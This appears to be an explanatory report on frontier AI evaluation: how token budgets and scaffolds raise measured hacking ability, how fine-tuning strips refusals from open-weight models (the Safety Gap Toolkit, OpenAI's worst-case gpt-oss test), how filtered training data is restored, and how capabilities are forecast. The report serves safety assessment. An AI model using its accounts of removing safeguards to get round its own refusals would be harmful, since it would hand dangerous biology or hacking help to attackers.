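Almost anyone can afford such runs. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Evaluators pay much more than an attacker would, because they need to run many tasks several times each. They can limit the expense by tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker gets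 the best value at the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a well-funded attacker might use a larger one.

In later tests, AISI measured the effect in time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon on narrow hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

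Token limits matter more for longer tasks because the number of tokens needed grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. By AISI's figures, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

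The results were very different for other kinds of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests, all with the same simple scaffold. The table shows the average gain when the computing budget is raised from the usual published level to a much higher one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
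|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems. The usual budgets for the two software tests were already large, so the small gains there do not show that computing is unimportant for those tests. AISI reported a gain of about 25% on software tasks when it raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, levelled off within a budget of only 16,000 tokens.

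AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The experiment with Humanity's Last Exam supports this: repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the testers told models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. An attacker often gets such feedback from the break-in attempt itself, which either works or fails. Someone who asks for advice on a medical or laboratory problem usually has to wait much longer to find out whether the advice was right.

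How the computing is divided also matters. Splitting one long run into ten short ones raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%, although making runs longer had hardly helped. But the testers counted a question as solved if any of the ten answers was good enough, and a patient may not be able to tell which one that is. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting added only about 3 points. The newest models generally gained less from splitting than older ones, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse.

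Some gains that seem to occur on a fixed model actually come from changes to its weights. A newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, AISI's second cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. AISI notes that its estimates can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release. An outsider who saw only the product name could easily attribute the gain to the scaffold.

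### When a better scaffold adds little

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of effort into their commercial coding agents. METR tested whether these agents do much better than a tester's generic software on long software tasks. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

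Neither commercial agent was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR recalculated the time horizons on random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR worried that Claude Code might have run short of tokens, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary estimate barely changed.

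The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its original plan after finding that the solution was poor. The companies built these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tests run without human involvement. METR acknowledges that its adapted versions of both agents were rough, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might do better.

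*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, argues that much of the practical progress of this period came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR missed it by testing only with its own software. METR staff replied under the post that they had tested both agents, which settles the question of what METR tested. Both sides could still be right about how much the agents added, because a coding agent may save a programmer a lot of time without extending what the model can finish alone. If so, a test of unsupervised work would understate what a skilled criminal could do with the same product.

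Scaffolds matter in some settings. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on several tests. They concluded that the choice of scaffold is in some cases nearly as informative as the choice of model. METR's preliminary runs suggest a milder effect, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Evaluators who use one scaffold for every model could therefore rank the models wrongly, even if no scaffold is best overall.

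### How far published tests trail the best setup

People outside AI labs often rely on academic papers to learn what AI can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared each paper's main model with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using an index that combines many benchmarks and is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150.

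The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. However, most papers do not give a test date, so for those Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Academic tests clearly trail the frontier, but probably by less than 10.45 points.

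This gap concerns the choice of model. There is less evidence about the setup, because few papers describe it. Among papers with available full text, only 21% of those testing models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those testing models that could use tools reported whether the models had any. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the possible loss with a software test score that falls from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine successive downgrades. They estimated six of the steps, and the three they measured also switch to an older model, so the example cannot show how much scaffolding or tools contribute.

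Developers run their safety tests on the newest model, which avoids the main weakness of these papers. But an official who reads that "AI" fails at some task may be reading about an old model tested with its reasoning turned off and no tools.

### Can later gains overturn a finding made at release?

Extra computing can add a lot to a model's hacking ability after release if the release test used a small budget. Extra tokens alone raised the time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out, and at that rate the rise equals about thirteen months of progress between models. A customer with $50 to spend could therefore get a day's skilled hacking from a model that had failed to do it in the release test.

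However, the developer could have bought those tokens on test day. If a score is still rising when the test ends, that is a reason to buy more tokens, especially as falling prices will let more people do the same. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require testers to keep adding computing until it no longer helps the model complete harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

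Gains from scaffolds that nobody has invented yet are harder to anticipate. None of these experiments ran one year's model with the next year's scaffolds, which is the comparison needed for a forecast. Some older gains were very large, such as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on memory bugs with better scaffolding. METR's more recent comparison suggests that, for long software tasks, a simple loop with plenty of tokens already provides most of the benefit of the best-known products. This result is encouraging for developers who test carefully, but it covers only two models and one kind of work.

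An evaluation's findings are more likely to remain valid after release for tasks like those in HealthBench, where the model gets little feedback and longer runs hardly help. Extending this to biology or chemistry in general would be risky, because a model connected to laboratory equipment can run the experiment and correct its mistakes. Evaluators who rule out a danger from a model that only gives advice, and cannot check it, have not ruled it out for a model with that equipment.

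Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could allow a smaller safety margin for later gains in capability if they watched how customers used a model and blocked risky enhancements as they appeared. A company that hosts its own model can do this by monitoring requests, limiting how often customers can call the model, or withdrawing a feature.

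## How much does fine-tuning add, and what changes when the weights are public?

Monitoring and restrictions of that kind work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can also fine-tune it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards, so the concern is a smaller number of determined people.

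Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by removing refusals, which exposes ability the model already has, or by teaching it something it could not do before. Removing refusals is cheap, and many teams have done it. Teaching new ability depends on the training data, the available compute and how thoroughly the developer has already trained the model. There is less evidence on how much ability fine-tuning can add.

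### Removing refusals

Safety training often leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes only how the model responds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes this kind of training as a "wrapper" around existing abilities. Further training can undo it, sometimes by accident, when a user fine-tunes the model for an unrelated, harmless task.

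Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much ability lies behind the refusals of open-weight models. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests in a separate set that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in this score between the released model and the same model without its safeguards. A direct test would pair dangerous questions with expert answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

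Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples removed the safeguards, as did a method that edits the weights without any training. In the biology tests on Meta's Llama 3 models, most of the originals complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

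The gap therefore widens with size. At 5% compliance, the largest model would score about 0.04 and the smallest about 0.03, so they look almost equally safe. At 95% compliance, they would score 0.81 and 0.52. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models followed the same pattern. A developer that tests only the released version could conclude that a new, larger model is no more dangerous than the last one, even though it would be more dangerous with its refusals removed.

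Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested just two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering, and that their score is a proxy. The score will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. Guessing also inflates it, because with four choices per question, a model that knows nothing but always complies would score about 0.25. Fine-tuning also had a drawback for the attacker, since it typically lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in larger models. Editing the weights caused no such loss.

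### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They acted as this attacker by fine-tuning a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

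Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's framework also covers, because the model was far from the High threshold there and they doubted a little more training would change that.

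For biology, the team trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist questions, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. Scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than the human experts. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures, despite specific training on that task.

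Training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges barely improved the model's hacking scores. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and from web browsing, and neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused a request in these tests, and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or giving up too early, which OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to overcome.

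Fine-tuning gpt-oss, then, mainly exposed or supported abilities the model already had and taught it little that was new. A model with less prior training might gain more.

OpenAI based its release decision partly on two comparisons. The first was with its own o3, a hosted model it had rated below High in both areas. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others, but the two scored about the same on average in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The second comparison was with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better at biology than these models, but on most tests at least one of them already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss.

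OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind these comparisons: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

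This test was much harder than the usual count of refusals, but it was not a true worst case. The training datasets were fairly small, the scaffolding was simple, and the team did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. The team was also limited to the methods and data available in mid-2025. Someone who downloads gpt-oss today can train it on the output of much stronger models. Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this, using successful hacking attempts by a precursor of o3, and saw little improvement. That result is somewhat reassuring, though a 2026 model's output would be far better training data.

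### Leaving the knowledge out

If safety training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, whose training data was not cut this way.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more thoroughly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two words from a list of suspect terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small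 classifier, which cleared about half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as before on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. The main comparison was with circuit-breaking, which was the harder of the two locks to remove in the sandbagging experiments.

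| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on text about biological threats | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tunes on unrelated, harmless text | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Puts a passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tunes and also supplies the passage | Fails | Fails |

Models with both protections also failed against the last attack. This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This argument is fair for a simple fact, but less so for a task where the model must find and combine many sources.

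Ten thousand steps is not much either. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The set of questions and documents they used as a harmless stand-in cost its creators over $200,000.

That argument fails where the missing data are easy to find. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models got worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed largely as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed families restored the lost performance, and took only about $80 of computing even for the largest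 model, which has 3 billion parameters. Some developers have cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), but that justification now looks weak for protein models.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them. Undoing it has taken time and skill, but an attacker can now hand some of that work to a coding agent.

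Results for language models remain more encouraging. *DETER* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering single tokens instead of whole documents became more effective as models grew. It also warns that measured durability depends heavily on the strength of the attack, and that better-chosen fine-tuning settings have greatly reduced the resistance reported for earlier defences. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* therefore applies only to the attacks the team tried, and a better attack could need fewer steps.

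Filters also need accurate labels for enormous amounts of text, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls a critical difficulty. A narrow filter may leave enough ordinary biology for a strong model to work out what was removed, while a broad one makes the model less useful to scientists. O'Brien and colleagues could not test this tradeoff on frontier models, because their own models were small and weaker than other open models of the same size. Their tests were also limited to multiple-choice questions about facts. Filtering seems much less suited to hacking, where the dangerous skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

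### Tests of newer open-weight models

Many published figures for the latest open-weight models still describe the version as shipped. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a new family of open models, compares four models on the same set of malicious tasks. K2-Horizon fully refused 58% of direct malicious requests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59%, Kimi K3 70% and GLM-5.2 72%. An attacker would get at least partial cooperation from any of the four on more than a quarter of these requests without altering the model. The figures don't measure what the models could do after fine-tuning, and a developer could raise these refusal rates without making the weights any safer.

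The American company Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case capabilities of Inkling, a model that handles text, images and sound. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) dates the release to 15 July 2026 and lists fine-tuning among the purposes of publishing the weights, so altered versions were part of the plan. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the study, along with internal tests and trials by four outside organisations. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

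Thinking Machines Lab adds that a model can raise the risk without being more capable than its rivals. So it also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling can process images and sound, or because it is easy to customise. Benchmarks for dangerous knowledge would not measure this.

### Why release changes what a test has to cover

A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistaken evaluation. If customers find a way to get dangerous help, the developer can retest the model, tighten its filters, restrict access to vetted users or take the model offline. Some harm may already have happened, but the developer can limit how long the mistake lasts.

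Developers cannot recall published weights, and releasing a safer version does not remove the old one from anyone's computer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes publication as having "no undo button" and points out that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. The model as shipped is therefore the least useful target for an evaluation here. The evaluation has to cover the model with its refusals removed, after skilled fine-tuning, with better tools and cheaper computing than exist on the day of the test.

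*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessing open models under malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to estimate their worst-case behaviour rigorously. Simulating the strongest attacker available, as OpenAI did, is a reasonable start. But no test can cover methods that nobody has invented, so the result will eventually go out of date while the weights remain public.

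Developers can delay releasing the weights, which is irreversible. Thinking Machines Lab proposes earlier stages such as monitored access to a hosted model, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders. Each stage lets the company see what users add to the model while it can still stop them. This would provide better evidence than a few weeks of internal testing, although even the last hosted stage cannot show what people will do without monitoring.

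Theft can put a hosted model in the same position. A thief who copies the weights can remove refusals and fine-tune the model, and the developer's filters, account bans and updates no longer apply. Fewer people hold a stolen model than a published one, at least until somebody leaks it. But anyone able to steal it probably has money and expertise, and so is closer to the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined than to an ordinary downloader.

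A developer should therefore decide how well to protect the weights based on what the model can do without refusals and after hostile fine-tuning. Astra's refusal rate on jailbreak tests, for example, is evidence about the risk from customers but not about the risk from someone who steals the weights.

### When equally capable weights are already public

Supporters of a particular release can reply that all this matters only if the model adds *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what existing technology already allows. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one does little to stop them, while publishing it still benefits researchers and companies. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no way to intervene once the weights were public.

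The argument is sound as far as it goes, and the evidence for gpt-oss may make it look weaker than it is. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model but not its competitors, which would probably have scored higher if they had been fine-tuned too. A fairer comparison would have made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition.

However, a developer that justifies an open release by pointing to what people can already extract from a hosted model is turning a temporary risk into a permanent one, since the company hosting that model could fix the jailbreak or retire the model. A rival's published weights are a better baseline because they will stay available.

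The reply is also weakest for the models that cause the most concern. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones in 2025. Weights stolen from a leading developer would probably be well ahead of anything public, so the thief would gain a great deal, as would users of an open release that sets a new record.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best public model before it. Each can truthfully say that its model added little, but together they have raised the best public score by ten points, and nobody can recall the published models. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such releases could reach High or Critical without any single clear jump, so they urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as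 the risk each release adds. They expected even small open models to reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

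## How well can the next model's capabilities be forecast?

Wallace and colleagues forecast that small open models would reach High. Developers make similar forecasts whenever they decide how much security to build for a model they have not trained yet. They can base them on the computing power that will go into the model, trends in published results, or the judgement of people who follow the field. Forecasts of broad ability a few months ahead have been fairly accurate, but safety policies depend more on forecasts of particular dangerous abilities, which have been less accurate.

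### From training computing to a test score

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Developers measure how badly a model does this on text it has not seen, and call the result its *loss*. A *scaling law* is a formula for how loss falls as training computing grows. In its simplest form it is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, and E is the error that would remain however much computing was used, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer estimates E, A and α by training a series of small models and fitting the formula to their errors. It then puts the planned model's C into the formula to predict its error. If α is 0.15, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing halves the removable part of the error.

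Loss usually falls smoothly enough with scale that a developer can predict a large model's loss before training it. But the developer can't tell from the loss whether the model can break into a network. Forecasting that requires a second curve, from loss to a benchmark score, which is much less reliable. If a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps will finish the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61%. A developer that tested only small models would see scores near zero and have almost nothing to fit the curve to.

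Scaling laws of this kind also leave out whatever the developer adds after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. And outsiders often don't know how much computing power the developer used.

### Trends across many models

Outsiders can forecast from published scores instead. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a weighted average, chosen to best separate strong models from weak ones, can summarise all of a model's scores. An *observational scaling law* links such a summary to computing power or release date, and then to the benchmark of interest.

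In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models, checking each method's forecasts against scores that were already known. For their own forecast, they used release date to predict Elo, a rating based on people's choices between two models' answers, and then used Elo to predict benchmark scores. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and that general-purpose agents with little elicitation would solve 54%.

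Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that it would be too low, because their method ignored recent gains from longer reasoning. Their two predictions, which assumed different levels of elicitation, were 33 points apart, so on this benchmark misjudging the elicitation could cause a larger error than misjudging the trend.

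### Trends in the length of tasks

METR's time horizon has become the most widely used measure for extrapolation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success, which amounts to

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

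where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, since a task with t = h gives a chance of one half. If b is 1, the model has a 20% chance on a task four times as long.

The time horizons of the best models have grown exponentially with release date, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In 2025, METR also tried straight-line and hyperbolic trends, but both fitted worse. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR rejected an S-shaped trend because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

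The estimated pace of progress depends on the period and tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, estimates that time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 on, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. With the old tasks, the estimate from 2023 was 165 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened it by about a month.

METR's next update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from it, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one work week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon after m months would then be

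2^(m/3.6) work weeks

The table also shows the result for a doubling time one month shorter and one month longer.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 months | 5.0 work weeks | 25 work weeks | 601 work weeks |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 work weeks | 10 work weeks | 102 work weeks |
| 4.6 months | 2.5 work weeks | 6.1 work weeks | 37 work weeks |

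The forecast with the shortest doubling time is twice as high as the one with the longest after six months, four times as high after a year and sixteen times as high after two years. A forecast for the next model can still be useful if its doubling time is wrong by a month, but a forecast for a model several generations later cannot.

A short-range forecast depends more on the estimate of current capabilities than on the estimated pace of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including for tasks that people tried and failed. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. At a doubling time of 3.6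 months, that error equals more than four months of progress.

The long tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. In the set METR used in January, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model roughly on trend, partly from information that Anthropic supplied. Evaluators in this position use the trend to interpret the test, so the result is weak evidence that the trend still holds.

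Some doublings of a model's time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the rapid growth of their horizons in those years may exaggerate how much they improved. If so, the continued growth since then is more impressive.

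The trend nevertheless gave a reasonable forecast for 2026. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A year's growth from there gives about 19 hours at the 196-day doubling time, 37 hours at the 131-day one and 93 hours at the 89-day one. The middle estimate, close to a 40-hour work week, was nearly right. However, METR had changed its tasks by then, and the forecast and result would no longer match if either horizon were off by a factor of 2.3.

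### How forecasters have done

People can use information that trend lines leave out, such as what developers are working on. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less of it, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

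| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

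On the four tests scored in percent, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average, while scores rose by 26 to 48 points. That is a good record for a year of such rapid change. The largest error was 20 points, on the hacking test. Based on some forecasters' explanations, Epoch AI suspects that they assumed the test would be hard rather than extrapolating the trend in its scores, and that they thought developers would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

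Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of his panel gave. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

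Todd's panel and the AI Digest's respondents both forecast results on FrontierMath. The respondents came much closer to the actual results, even though they answered months earlier. They were a self-selected group who expected fast progress, which is what happened. Their accuracy may reflect that outlook more than skill, and they might have overestimated progress in a slower year.

Todd blames two mistakes for his early errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both.

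Some forecasts missed by far more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR estimated that GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

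Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 may have been first too low and then too high. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The time horizon of one work week that Faisal reports in November is at Cotra's 80th percentile from January and well below her March forecast.

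People did most of the research during the period these records cover. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. The report estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. If that continues, extrapolations from past data will be too low. METR's doubling times do not show the same acceleration. Its November update gives about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days it had estimated in January for the period from 2024. The speed-up estimate and the November doubling time rest on different measures and different sets of models, so neither refutes the other.

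### Why a particular dangerous ability is harder to forecast

Models' improvement at hacking was one of the clearest surprises of 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, an OpenAI employee attributed the growing risk mainly to models' ability to work for long periods.

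The jump was large partly because the score started near the middle of an S-shaped curve, where scores change fastest. If success on these challenges follows the usual logistic curve, the improvement that raised OpenAI's score from 27% to 76% would have raised a score of 2% to only 15%. An evaluator watching that lower score would have seen modest progress, and the next equal improvement would have raised it to about 60%.

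A broad index changes more steadily than performance on a single ability because it averages over many tasks. A new model may do unexpectedly well on some tasks and badly on others, and much of this cancels out in the average. A single ability lacks this averaging, which makes it harder to forecast. Success may depend on whether the developer happened to train for it, or on one step that every earlier model got wrong.

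In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around the model's time horizon, and always failed at another third. On the rest, the outcome varied from run to run. Even a forecaster who had predicted the horizon exactly could not have known from it which group a particular hacking task would fall into. The uncertainty is greater outside software, since METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

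Rare behaviour needs another kind of forecast, because a model may give dangerous help too seldom for any test of reasonable size to catch. If it does so once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of showing the problem, but ten million customer requests will almost certainly produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, then uses the statistics of extreme values to predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

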